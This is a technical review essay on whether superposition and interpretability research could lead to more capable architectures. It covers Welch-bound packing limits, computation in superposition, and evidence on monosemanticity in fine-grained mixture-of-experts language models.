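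More recent tests also suggest that most architectural ideas fail. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 newer changes with a baseline model of 1.2 billion parameters. All the models had the same training data and used nearly the same computation per step. After a correction for the number of tests, only two changes clearly raised average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. One of them failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. The other, which sets small attention weights to zero, raised accuracy from 48.3 to 49.2 percent at the smaller size.

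The team chose the 19 changes by hand and did not tune the training settings for each, so some may work better than they did in these tests. None was an MoE design. Still, a new idea for improving the transformer will probably fail, whether or not it came from interpretability.

Potts (2025) argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that ideas from interpretability need not be the highly customized kind that Sutton warns against. Early transformers had a separate code for each absolute position in the text. Researchers studied how the models represented position, found the limits of this scheme, and developed others that helped make today's very long inputs possible. Potts argues that scaling up the old scheme would not have been enough.

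Sutton objects to building in the *contents* of minds, such as ideas about space or objects, and recommends building in only general methods for discovering them. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) router fits this recommendation, since training determines what each expert does. A designer who assigned each neuron a concept by hand would be doing what Sutton warns against. The bitter lesson therefore implies low capability risk only if building in such structure by hand is the only way designers can use superposition theory.

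### Artifacts and insights

The case against capability risk differs for this research's tools and its ideas. A trained SAE is a particular set of directions for one part of one model, whereas designers could apply a theory of how networks store features to every model they build afterward.

Hobbhahn and Chan draw a similar distinction. They suggest that a major breakthrough in understanding superposition could lead to more efficient architectures, for example ones that cut the computation transformers need by a factor of ten, though they offer no calculation for that figure. In a footnote, they add that much depends on what the solution looks like. A sparse coding scheme, such as an SAE provides, is "less likely to be capabilities advancing than a fundamental insight into transformers" that would let people decode features throughout the network.

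SAEs lose information and take a lot of compute to run, which is a good reason not to build one into a product but no reason to think that a theory of superposition is false or useless. If researchers learn something general from an SAE, others can use the result without training their own. The main design proposals so far did not depend on SAEs. Elhage's group reasoned from toy models and FLOP counts, Kong's group got most of its gains by splitting neurons at random, and Liu's group varied the weight decay in a toy model.

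When researchers use an SAE as a measuring instrument, its accuracy matters more than how much compute it uses, because a designer who relied on an SAE that misses many features could draw wrong conclusions.

Casper's tradeoff also gives little reassurance about the theory of superposition. The tradeoff concerns models that people have made more interpretable, but a designer who understands superposition could add more of it, as Liu's group proposes, rather than reduce it.

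The history of MoE and the bitter lesson do apply to the theory. A correct theory adds little if engineers would soon have found the same designs anyway, or if simpler models overtake those designs with more computation. But both arguments rely on past experience, which may be a poor guide here. Hobbhahn and Chan warn that interpretability may have produced few capability gains only because it is still too far behind the state of the art, and that this could change if it catches up. The case for low risk is therefore considerably stronger for trained SAEs than for the theory.

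### Where the two views part

The disagreement comes down to six questions:

- How much headroom is left? Trained networks may already be close to the best amount of superposition for their architecture.
- Have MoE models already collected the gain? *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* suggests that they could dedicate whole experts to particular combinations of features. The more they do so, the less designers can gain by reducing superposition further.
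- Do sparser or more interpretable designs save time and money on real hardware, or only FLOPs on paper?
- How faithful are SAEs on large models, and at what cost? A cheap and accurate SAE could guide a designer's choices or even replace part of a model, which would undo much of the case that trained SAEs are harmless.
- Can developers improve models by using features in other ways, without a new architecture? *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) argues that SAEs are powerful for finding concepts that nobody was looking for, but may be less effective for acting on known ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists another possible use as an open question, whether interpretability can help people draw out more of a model's existing abilities.
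- Have interpretability findings led to better architectures before? Potts says that they clearly have, and gives several examples. Chan knew of none that had contributed to a state-of-the-art model.

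## Whether trained networks already use superposition near its limit

If training already packs features about as well as geometry allows, designers have little to gain from packing them better. Storing features and computing with them have very different limits, so we need to test separately whether networks are near each one.

### The geometric limit on overlap

Suppose a network stores v features as unit vectors in m dimensions, with v larger than m. The overlap between two vectors, measured by their dot product, determines how much one feature interferes with the other. Some overlap is unavoidable, and the Welch bound, which Lloyd Welch published in 1974, sets a lower limit on it.

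Shi and colleagues derive it from the table of all the dot products, G = WᵀW, where the columns of W are the directions. Every diagonal entry of G is 1, so the diagonal adds up to v, and so do the eigenvalues of G. At most m of those eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions lie in m dimensions. Numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal, so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least m(v/m)², or v²/m. The squared entries of G have the same total. The diagonal accounts for v of it, which leaves

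Σ (overlap)² ≥ v²/m − v = v(v − m)/m

for the v(v − 1) entries off the diagonal. Their average is therefore at least (v − m)/(m(v − 1)). The largest squared overlap can't be below the average, so

largest overlap ≥ √((v − m)/(m(v − 1)))

For five directions in a plane (v = 5, m = 2), the lowest possible average squared overlap is 0.375. The toy model's pentagon reaches this minimum, because its overlaps of 0.31 and −0.81 have squares of 0.095 and 0.655, which average 0.375. However, its largest overlap in magnitude, 0.81, is well above the bound of 0.61.

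With 50,000 features, roughly the number of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the bound gives these figures:

| Width m | Lowest possible average squared overlap | Average for random directions | Lowest possible largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.00096 | 0.00098 | 0.031 |
| 2,048 | 0.00047 | 0.00049 | 0.022 |

Two random directions in a space of width m have an expected squared overlap of exactly 1/m. This is only 2 percent above the minimum average at width 1,024 and 4 percent above it at width 2,048, so better packing can't reduce the average by more than that. The number of features also has little effect. At width 1,024, going from 50,000 features to a million raises the lower bound on the largest overlap only from 0.0309 to 0.0312.

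With random directions, the largest overlap among the 1.25 billion pairs at width 1,024 would be about 0.19, six times the bound. Careful packing could remove such large overlaps, but few pairs have them, so the benefit depends on how heavily the loss penalizes rare, large errors.

The typical error depends far more on the width and the number of active features than on how the features are arranged. If 100 features of strength 1 are active in a 4,096-dimensional stream, the reading for an absent feature is typically off by √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. Halving that error takes four times the width.

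### Loss and width in language models

Liu, Liu and Gore connected this geometry to scaling laws, the regular fall in loss as models grow. Their version of the toy model uses weight decay to control the amount of superposition, and it behaves differently when superposition is weak than when it is strong.

With weak superposition, a network of width m represents the m most common features, each in its own dimension, and leaves out the rest, so its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the omitted features. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, that total falls as 1/m^(α−1). At α = 1.5, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 29 percent.

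With strong superposition, the network represents nearly all the features, and its loss comes from their overlaps. Since the average squared overlap is about 1/m in a network of width m, the loss also falls as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies.

Liu's group then tested the prediction on four families of open language models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the output layer, the matrix that turns the final stream vector into a score for every token. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. They also fitted the models' losses with the formula

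L = C/m^a + L₀

where L₀ is the part of the loss that does not depend on width. The exponent a came out at 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width removes about 47 percent of the width-dependent loss. An estimate from the published scaling law for DeepMind's Chinchilla models gave 0.88 ± 0.06.

This is good evidence that the output layers of language models are in strong superposition. It is weaker evidence that their packing is close to the best possible, because overlaps would fall in proportion to 1/m whether they equaled 1/m or 2/m. If the overlaps are close to 1/m, the learned directions are packed no better than random ones.

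Treating tokens as features also limits the result. The vocabularies of these models contain roughly 50,000 to 150,000 tokens, whereas the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents. Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis does not measure the intermediate layers, where a model represents most of what it has computed about a text. Wider models usually have more layers too, so some of the improvement that the fit attributes to width may come from depth. Other theories also predict a loss proportional to 1/m, including one in which many parts of a network do the same task with independent errors. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when width or feature frequencies change.

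### Whether better packing could change the scaling

Liu's group thinks that for natural language, a model's loss can't fall faster than 1/m as its width m grows, because token frequencies have α close to 1. A faster decline may be possible for specialized data in which a few features are far more common than the rest.

The researchers reason that about m²/2 directions might be able to share m dimensions with small, nearly equal overlaps. If the network reserved this arrangement for the most common features, interference between them would be negligible and most of the loss would come from the other features. In the worst case, the loss would then fall as 1/m^(2(α−1)), which is faster than 1/m when α is above 1.5. At α = 2, doubling the width m would cut the loss to a quarter. This is a conjecture, but the predicted exponents roughly match those the researchers measured in the toy model.

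Evidence from Liu's group about language models weakens the group's advice to encourage superposition. In the toy model, the large gain comes from moving from weak to strong superposition, so a language model that is already strongly superposed can't make that gain. nGPT, a transformer that keeps its vectors at length 1, outperforms standard transformers, but by the group's measure standard transformers are already strongly superposed. Liu's group acknowledge that nGPT, and new optimizers that keep training stable without weight decay, may improve only the coefficient C and leave the exponent unchanged. To attribute even an improvement in C to superposition, researchers would have to compare overlaps in nGPT with those in a matched standard transformer and show that they account for the difference in loss.

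### How trained directions compare with the bound

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) directly compares 40 published matrices with the minimum average. The matrices are the decoders of 24 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and the output matrices of 16 feed-forward layers in a small language model, LFM2.5-350M. For each matrix, the paper calculates the average squared interference under the best linear readout, which may read a feature along a different direction from the one the network uses to write it.

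Random matrices of the same shapes came within 0.05 percent of the minimum. All 40 trained matrices were further from it, by 0.5 to 20 percent, so their directions were spaced slightly worse than random ones.

The excess comes entirely from unevenness in the features' leverages. A feature's leverage is roughly the share of a dimension that it has to itself. The leverages always add up to m, and the average interference reaches its minimum only when they are all equal. To find out whether the unevenness came from the SAE training method, Borobia and colleagues compared SAEs trained on a small language model with SAEs trained the same way on a copy with random weights. The random copy's SAEs were within 0.7 percent of the minimum, and the trained model's were further from it in all ten layers. The unevenness therefore seems to reflect what the model learned, though the comparison covers only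 one model.

Uneven spacing is not necessarily wasteful. The minimum weights every pair of features equally, but a network can reduce its loss by giving common features more room and crowding rare ones. An arrangement can also reach the minimum and be useless. Borobia's group give the example of a network that uses the same set of perpendicular directions several times. Its leverages are all equal, so it meets the bound exactly, but no readout can distinguish two features that have the same direction.

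The distance from the minimum therefore doesn't measure how close a network is to its lowest possible loss, but it does limit the gain from more even spacing. If the full 20 percent excess in the worst matrix were waste, removing it would reduce average interference about as much as widening the stream by 20 percent. Most of the matrices would gain less.

Networks have more room for improvement in how they read features. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a width nearly proportional to k² to read every combination of k active features accurately. A decoder that searches for a small set of features consistent with the whole vector needs a width proportional only to k log(v/k), where v is the total number of features. With 100 active features out of a million, k² is 10,000 and k log(v/k) is about 920, although both formulas leave out constant factors. A narrow stream could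 therefore carry many more active features than a linear map can recover. However, the search takes many steps for each vector, whereas a transformer layer reads the stream with one matrix multiplication, so switching to a search would reduce the width needed but require more arithmetic.

### Computing more functions than there are neurons

Besides storing features, a layer must compute new ones from those it receives. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a layer that must compute the logical AND of every pair of m true-or-false inputs. One neuron can compute one AND exactly as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 inputs require 499,500 neurons.

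Their alternative connects each neuron to a random set of inputs, and the neuron fires whenever at least two of them are active. To read the AND of inputs A and B, the network averages all the neurons connected to both.

Suppose the layer has 10,000 neurons and each has a 5 percent chance of being connected to any given input. About 25 neurons are then connected to both A and B. If only A and B are active, all 25 output 1, so their average is 1. If only A and C are active, about one in twenty of those 25 neurons is also connected to C and fires, so the average is about 0.05. On average, 10,000 neurons can thus approximate all 499,500 ANDs when few inputs are active. Some pairs will by chance share few neurons and have larger errors, so guaranteeing a small error for every pair takes more neurons.

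Hänni and colleagues prove that with a fixed limit on the number of active inputs, the width a network needs grows only as a power of log m. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, it grows roughly as √m. Errors would build up in a deep network, so they alternate computing layers with layers that correct errors. A network of width d can then imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5, using two layers for each layer of the circuit. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a network with 1,000 neurons per layer could imitate a circuit with about 32,000 logic gates per layer.

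### A limit set by parameters

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, used a counting argument to find an upper limit on how many features a network can compute. Suppose that one architecture, given suitable weights, must be able to compute any ordered list of q ANDs. Each order is a different function, so the architecture needs at least q! different weight settings, and distinguishing them takes about q log₂ q bits. If the architecture has a constant number of n × n matrices and each weight holds a fixed number of bits, then n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features.

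A single 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with one bit per weight holds 1,048,576 bits, enough to specify about 65,000 ANDs, or 64 per neuron. The number of features that n neurons could store without computing with them grows exponentially with n. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that computes q ANDs with on the order of √q log q neurons, which exceeds the minimum by a factor of only about √(log q).

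Hänni's construction doesn't contradict this limit, because the two results concern different tasks. Shi and colleagues explain that computing the AND of every pair is one fixed function, so the weights don't have to specify which ANDs to compute or in what order. A language model has to compute particular features that depend on its training data, which is closer to Adler and Shavit's setting.

In that setting, superposition saves neurons but not parameters. If every input has its own dimension, a wide network that computes q ANDs with one neuron each needs only 2q incoming weights, two per neuron. Adler and Shavit's narrower network uses on the order of q log² q parameters. The wide network also has to store where its connections go, but it isn't obviously more wasteful. Its extra neurons are a disadvantage only if idle neurons use computation, which is the FLOP argument again.

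Adler and Shavit also see their result as a limit on compression, since pruning or distilling a model can't remove information it needs. The limit applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any function in a large family. Shi's group note that a particular function may have a much smaller implementation, so the result doesn't show how far engineers can compress a given language model.

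These results describe growth rates and may reveal little about networks of realistic size. Hänni's simplest theorem uses a width proportional to log⁸ m. Shi's group calculate that this factor alone is about 25 billion for a million inputs. Allowing errors of up to 0.1 multiplies it by 100, to 2.5 trillion neurons, whereas using one neuron for each pair of inputs would take only 500 billion. The theorems therefore don't show how many functions a layer of a few thousand neurons could compute, or how close a trained layer comes to its limit.

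### Whether training produces computation in superposition

It's hard to tell whether trained networks use such circuits. Hänni's group prove that a wide enough network with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable, so being able to read an AND from a trained network doesn't show that the network learned to compute it or uses it.

Small networks give clearer evidence because researchers can inspect all of their weights. In the absolute-value network with more features than neurons, Elhage and colleagues found neurons that served two features unequally. For example, a neuron might have input weights of 2 and −½ for the two features and output weights of ½ and 2. Each feature's input and output weights multiply to 1 or −1, so the neuron gives the right absolute value on that feature's own output. But the first feature also adds 4 times its magnitude to the second feature's output, while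 the second adds only a quarter of its magnitude to the first's. Another neuron corrects the larger error by pushing the second feature's output below zero, and the final ReLU sets the negative result to zero.

This shows that training can produce computation in superposition, but not that it produces the circuits in the proofs. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy model that performs the all-pairs AND task with a dense circuit instead of Hänni's sparse one. In wider layers, more neurons share each computation, which reduces the error.

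Another apparent example turned out to be a mistake. In 2025 Braun and others presented a network with 50 neurons that seemed to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. A network that computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the others would have a loss of 0.0833 per feature, and theirs did better. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the way the model embedded its inputs. The embedding directions were not quite perpendicular, so the network was in effect learning

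y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M mixes a little of every other input into each output. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. A network that had already learned the mixed task also returned to the higher loss after further training without M.

*Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) removed the mixing. With squared error as the loss, the network still computed half of the 100 functions and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it computed all of them about equally well. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

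The failure under squared error doesn't mean that training missed a better solution. When a single feature is active and its value is positive, no way of sharing neurons has a lower error than ignoring 50 of the 100 features. On these inputs, the network multiplies the input by a matrix of rank at most 50, while the correct matrix is the 100 × 100 identity. The closest matrix of rank 50 has a total squared error of 50, which is exactly the error of a network that ignores 50 features. This limit doesn't apply to the absolute-value network, because the ReLU on its outputs can remove small errors.

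Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried many hand-designed assignments of features to neurons, and the trained network did better than all of them on the fourth-power loss. The best design had 1.12 times the trained network's loss, simple random assignments had 1.9 times, and ignoring half the features had 28 times. The fourth powers exaggerate these differences. In terms of error size, the best design was about 3 percent worse than the trained network, the random assignment 17 percent worse, and ignoring half the features 130 percent worse. Sharing neurons at random thus achieved most of the improvement over ignoring half the features.

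The advantage over random arrangements may shrink further in larger networks. Borobia's group trained 400 small networks and measured how many features could be active at once with every feature still guaranteed to be detectable by a linear rule. With the fourth-power loss, this number rose from about 4.5 to 10.5 as they widened the layer to 400 neurons, but the advantage over an untrained arrangement fell from 42 to 18 percent. Language models are far wider and train on neither of these losses, so the trend may not continue.

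### The best amount for one architecture

Evidence that training uses superposition well in one architecture does not make that architecture the best one. Within one architecture, small changes in superposition make little difference because, as Elhage and colleagues argued, training should settle where the loss is flat. If s is the amount of superposition and s* is the amount with the lowest loss, then near s* the loss is approximately

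L(s) ≈ L(s*) + ½c(s − s*)²

for some positive constant c. There is no term proportional to (s − s*) because the slope is zero at the minimum. If reducing superposition by 10 percent raised the loss by 0.01, reducing it by 1 percent would raise the loss by only 0.0001.

The argument assumes that training minimizes the loss L alone. Developers usually add a penalty such as weight decay, so training minimizes L + λR, where R is the penalty and λ its strength. At the minimum of this sum, the slope of L is −λ times the slope of R, which is usually not zero, so a small change in superposition could lower L. But developers already adjust weight decay by trial and error, so they may have found most of that gain without knowing superposition was involved.

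Larger gains would require changing the conditions that set the limits. The Welch bound depends on the width of the stream, and the failure under squared error depends on the lack of a ReLU on the outputs. Adler and Shavit's limit depends on how many weights the network *stores*, not how many it uses per token. A network that stores many more weights than it uses can therefore compute more features without more arithmetic per token. Mixture-of-experts models already work this way, so a new design would have to improve on them, not just on dense models.

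## Whether mixture-of-experts models are already becoming monosemantic

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models have moved toward using more, smaller experts and activating a smaller share of them for each token. If this also makes the models monosemantic, developers are already getting the efficiency gain expected, under the FLOP argument, from giving features their own neurons, and superposition research has less left to contribute. The savings in computation are well established, but the evidence that experts are becoming monosemantic is weaker, and some results suggest they are not.

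### Splitting experts

Designers of early MoE language models usually made each expert as large as the feed-forward layer it replaced. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, found that this is almost never the best size. They define the granularity of an MoE layer as

G = d_ff / d_expert

where d_ff is the number of neurons in an ordinary feed-forward layer and d_expert is the number in one expert. At G = 1, each token goes to one full-size expert. At G = 4, each token goes to four experts of a quarter the size, so it still uses the same number of neurons. The expansion rate is the ratio of all the parameters in the MoE layer to those in the ordinary layer, and the number of experts is G times the expansion rate.

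Smaller experts help because the router can combine them. *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) gives the example of text on three topics in three languages. The layer needs nine experts to cover every pairing if each token uses one, but only six smaller experts if each token uses two, one for the topic and one for the language. With 100 topics and 100 languages, it would need 10,000 experts in the first case and 200 in the second.

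To measure the benefit, Krajewski's group ran over 100 experiments on models with 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters. They varied G from 1 to 16 and kept the expansion rate at 64. The losses fitted the formula

L = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1/G^0.58)/N^0.115 + 30.8/D^0.147

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Raising G from 1 to 16 lowers the numerator of the second term from 20.2 to 18.5. That looks small, but the exponent on N is also small, so a model with G = 1 would need about 2.1 times as many parameters to get the same reduction.

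The group estimates that a well-configured MoE model trained with 10²⁰ FLOPs matches a dense model trained with 20 times as many, and that the saving exceeds a factor of 40 at 10²⁵ FLOPs. The second figure is an extrapolation, because their largest experiment would have used less than 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs even if every parameter had been active.

Splitting also adds work for the router, which must score every expert. In a model with a 1,000-dimensional stream and an expansion rate of 64, the router has 64,000 weights at G = 1 and about 1 million at G = 16, compared with 8 million weights in the active experts. When Krajewski and colleagues compared small models by training time on real chips, G = 8 did best. At G = 16, the extra time spent on routing outweighed the gain from splitting.

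Dai and colleagues proposed smaller experts at about the same time. In their DeepSeekMoE design, some experts run for every token and are meant to hold common knowledge, so that the others don't each have to learn it. With about 40 percent as much computation, a 16-billion-parameter version performed about as well as DeepSeek's dense 7-billion-parameter model, which had trained on the same text.

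### A million experts

*Mixture of A Million Experts* (He, 2024) splits experts down to single neurons, the smallest size possible. Its PEER (parameter efficient expert retrieval) layer has 1,048,576 experts, and each token uses 128 of them.

Scoring a million experts for every token would take far more computation than running 128 of them. PEER avoids this by giving each expert a key made of two halves, each drawn from a separate list of 1,024 half-keys. The router turns the token's vector into a query, splits the query in two, and compares each half with its own list. It keeps the best 16 from each list and searches the 256 possible pairings. A pairing's score is the sum of its two half-scores, so the best 16 experts must be among those 256. The search takes 2,048 half-length comparisons instead of about a million full-length ones. PEER does this eight times per token with different queries,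 which gives the 128 experts.

With a training budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a model with a PEER layer reached a perplexity of 16.45 on web text. A model with 128 conventional experts reached 17.12 and a dense model 18.31. In each sparse model, only the middle feed-forward layer differed from the dense version.

PEER comes close to the design that the FLOP argument favors, but this comparison counts only FLOPs, not running time.

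### How sparse current models are

In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) note that the ten highest-ranked models with published architectures on Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking platform, are all MoE models. The number of experts varies widely. Most of the figures below come from *The Expert Strikes Back*.

| Model | Experts per layer | Active per token | Share active |
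|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 12.5% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 6.3% |
| Kimi K2 and Motif 3 | 384 | 8 | 2.1% |
| PEER (experimental) | 1,048,576 | 128 | 0.01% |

Splitting experts into smaller ones does not by itself make routing sparser, because the router selects proportionally more of them. Routing becomes sparser only when the layer stores more parameters for each one it uses. Krajewski's group kept that ratio fixed, so their formula can't predict the best share of parameters to use. A later paper, *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), fits a formula that includes the number of active parameters as a separate variable.

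### Superposition in toy MoE models

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, by Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, adds a router to the toy model of superposition. Each expert has its own matrix W, which it uses to compress and reconstruct the input. The inputs had 100 features, and every model had 20 hidden dimensions in total. The dense model used all 20 on every input. The MoE models used one of four experts with five dimensions each, two of ten experts with two dimensions each, or five of twenty experts with one dimension each.

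The researchers measured superposition by counting features per dimension. A feature that an expert fully represents has a direction of length about 1, and a feature that it ignores has length 0. The sum of the squared lengths is therefore roughly the number of features the expert represents. Dividing by its number of dimensions gives a value above 1 if the features are in superposition. For a whole MoE model, the measure is

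(1/k) Σ pₑ ‖Wₑ‖²/m

where k is the number of active experts, m is the number of dimensions in each, ‖Wₑ‖² is the sum of squared lengths in expert e, and pₑ reflects how often the router uses that expert. The dense model had the most features per dimension. The MoE models stayed near 1, and the value fell as the number of experts rose.

The fall in superposition as experts are added is less certain than the difference between the dense and MoE models. Dividing by k gives an average only if pₑ is the probability that expert e runs, because those probabilities add up to k. The researchers also describe pₑ as the router's average normalized weight, and those weights add up to 1. If they used the weights, the formula understates superposition by a factor of two in the ten-expert model and five in the twenty-expert model. The four-expert model is unaffected because it runs one expert at a time.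 The MoE models also all ran 20 to 25 percent of their experts at a time, so comparing them shows the effect of the number and size of experts more than the effect of sparser routing.

Less superposition did not mean lower loss. The dense model had the lowest loss at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The dense model also used four or five times as many dimensions per input, so the comparison can't show which design is better for a given amount of computation.

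In a second experiment, Chaudhari's group gave the dense and MoE models equal numbers of active dimensions and used only two or three features. As a feature becomes rarer or more important, dense toy models switch abruptly between ignoring it, giving it its own dimension, and storing it in superposition. In MoE models with two or three experts, most of these changes were gradual. At least one expert usually had less superposition than the dense model. The researchers' explanation is that two features can't interfere if the router sends them to different experts.

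Even in these toy models, many experts were far from monosemantic. The researchers trained 100 models with ten experts each, starting the routers from ordinary random weights. Of the 1,000 experts, 461 did not represent a single feature free of superposition, and another 387 represented only one. The researchers also prove that, if few enough features are active at once, an MoE model can avoid superposition without losing accuracy. But the proof uses a separate expert for every combination of active features. With 100 features and up to five active at once, that would take about 75 million experts.

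### Probing neurons in language models

*The Expert Strikes Back*, by Herbst, Wermter and Lee, looks for the same effect in six MoE and six dense language models. They were ordinary models, unlike Monet and MoE-X, which researchers designed to be interpretable. Chaudhari's group used "monosemantic" to mean that features do not overlap, whereas Herbst's group used it to mean that a single neuron corresponds to a single concept, and tested for that.

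The method, k-sparse probing, tests how well a simple classifier can detect a concept from only k neurons. The researchers chose 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 features of the typesetting language LaTeX, 20 features of computer code, and 10 properties of text, such as whether a token contains a digit. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without. They picked the k neurons whose average activations differed most between the two halves, trained the classifier on three quarters of the tokens, and tested it on the rest. If the classifier works about as well with one neuron as with 64, that one neuron is enough to detect the concept.

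They repeated this for every layer of the dense models and every expert in every layer of the MoE models, and reported the best result for each concept. They measured performance with the F1 score, which reaches 1 only if the classifier finds every example with no false positives. The MoE models did better in all four categories. Their advantage was largest at k = 1, where they often scored close to their maximum using a single neuron.

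A larger total number of parameters might explain this, so the researchers compared two models from the same family with about 7 billion parameters each. OLMoE-1B-7B uses about 1 billion of them per token, while OLMo-7B is dense and uses them all. OLMoE scored clearly higher. Among the MoE models, Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts per token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6 percent. Herbst's group concluded that sparse routing makes neurons more monosemantic, and that this is a side effect of the industry's move toward sparser models.

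### Whether the comparison is fair

Reporting the best probe result favors models with more probes. OLMo-7B has 32 layers and so has 32 probes per concept. OLMoE has 64 experts in each of 16 layers, which gives it 1,024. Mixtral has 256 and Qwen3 has 6,144.

The MoE probes are also noisier, because each one uses only the tokens that the router sent to that expert. An average OLMoE expert receives an eighth of the 5,000 tokens, about 156 of which are used for testing, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer. Scores from a smaller test set vary more by chance, so the highest score is likely to be more inflated.

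Suppose that no model has any real advantage and every one-neuron probe is right 80 percent of the time. If the test tokens also decide the winner, and the probes' errors are independent, the winning scores would be roughly as follows:

| Model | Probes entered | Test tokens per probe | Expected best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | 32 | 1,250 | 82% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 256 | 313 | 86% |
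| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1,024 | 156 | 90% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 78 | 95% |

Selection alone could thus produce both main findings, the advantage of MoE over dense models and the improvement with sparser routing. But the calculation uses accuracy instead of F1 and assumes that probes are equally good and independent, which real probes are not, so it does not show how much of the measured difference comes from selection.

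Filtering the tokens can also inflate a probe's F1 score. Suppose an expert receives 20 percent of the tokens with a concept and 2 percent of those without it. From the original 2,500 tokens of each kind, it gets 500 with the concept and 50 without. A probe that ignored the neuron and always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on the original balanced tokens. The increase would come from the router, which sent the expert far more tokens with the concept than without it. The paper acknowledges that the router acts as a first filter, but it describes no rebalancing of the tokens afterward.

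A fairer test would choose the best probe on one set of tokens and score it on another. It would include the tokens that the router sent to other experts and count the neuron as inactive on them. It would also divide the dense model's neurons at random into as many groups as the MoE model has experts, so that the best probe was chosen from the same number of candidates in both models. The MoE models might still score higher, but the one-neuron result would describe at most 58 neurons per model, one for each concept, out of about a million in OLMoE. Most of the concepts also concern grammar or formatting, which are much simpler than many of the features researchers hope to find.

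### What whole experts respond to

Herbst's group also labeled entire experts. They gave a language model 20 of the 40 text snippets in which an expert's output was largest and asked it for a one-sentence label. To test the label, they had the model use it in a separate call to distinguish the expert's other strong snippets from those of different experts. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8. The group concluded that experts perform narrow tasks instead of covering broad subjects. For example, one expert in OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, and another completes the terminology of role-playing games.

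These labels describe an expert's 40 strongest snippets, which may not resemble the rest of the text it processes. The snippets came from 2 million tokens, of which an average OLMoE expert would process about 250,000.

The researchers also checked whether the labels predict an expert's effects. For 30 experts in OLMoE, they wrote prompts in which the expert should promote a particular word. In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to that word. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. On prompts written for other experts, the router skipped the expert 80 percent of the time, compared with 87.5 percent if it picked eight of the 64 experts at random. The test is good evidence that a label predicts when an expert runs, but weaker evidence about what the expert contributes.

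Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same model. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 latents that best predict when the router selects each expert, and sorted descriptions of the latents into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 latents would fall into one cluster if it covered a single coherent subject, and into about 16.6 if they were a random collection. The average was 10.8 clusters for a late layer of OLMoE and 11.3 for one in gpt-oss-20b. By this measure, an expert responds to varied, unrelated features, though they are somewhat less varied than chance would produce.

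The two findings may be partly compatible. An expert that closes brackets could respond to latents for LaTeX, computer code and web addresses. Clustering by meaning would count these as separate subjects even though the task is the same, and so would exaggerate how mixed the expert's work is. Herbst's method probably understates this, because it uses only the strongest snippets.

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey agree that single experts are polysemantic, but found much clearer patterns in the sequence of experts that a token passes through. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon follows different paths through 48 layers depending on whether it introduces a list, separates hours from minutes, or marks a data type in code. In gpt-oss-20b, tokens with the same path through nine middle layers tend to share a meaning, even across languages. For example, the English and Chinese words for "overseas" followed the same path.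 *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) also reports that, in a model with 8,192 small experts, the word "bank" activated mostly different experts in a sentence about a river than in one about finance.

Interpretable paths are less surprising than interpretable experts would be, because a path is much more specific. The analysis by Ye and colleagues records one of 32 experts in each of nine layers, which allows about 35 trillion paths. Tokens that share a path must be similar enough for nine different routers to select the same experts for them. This makes paths useful for interpretation, but it doesn't mean that each neuron inside an expert now represents only one feature.

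### Why engineers chose small experts

The main steps toward fine-grained MoE came before the evidence about interpretability. DeepSeekMoE, the granularity formula and PEER all appeared in 2024, while the toy study by Chaudhari's group followed in 2025 and the probing study in 2026. But superposition theory dates from 2022, so it could have influenced the designs.

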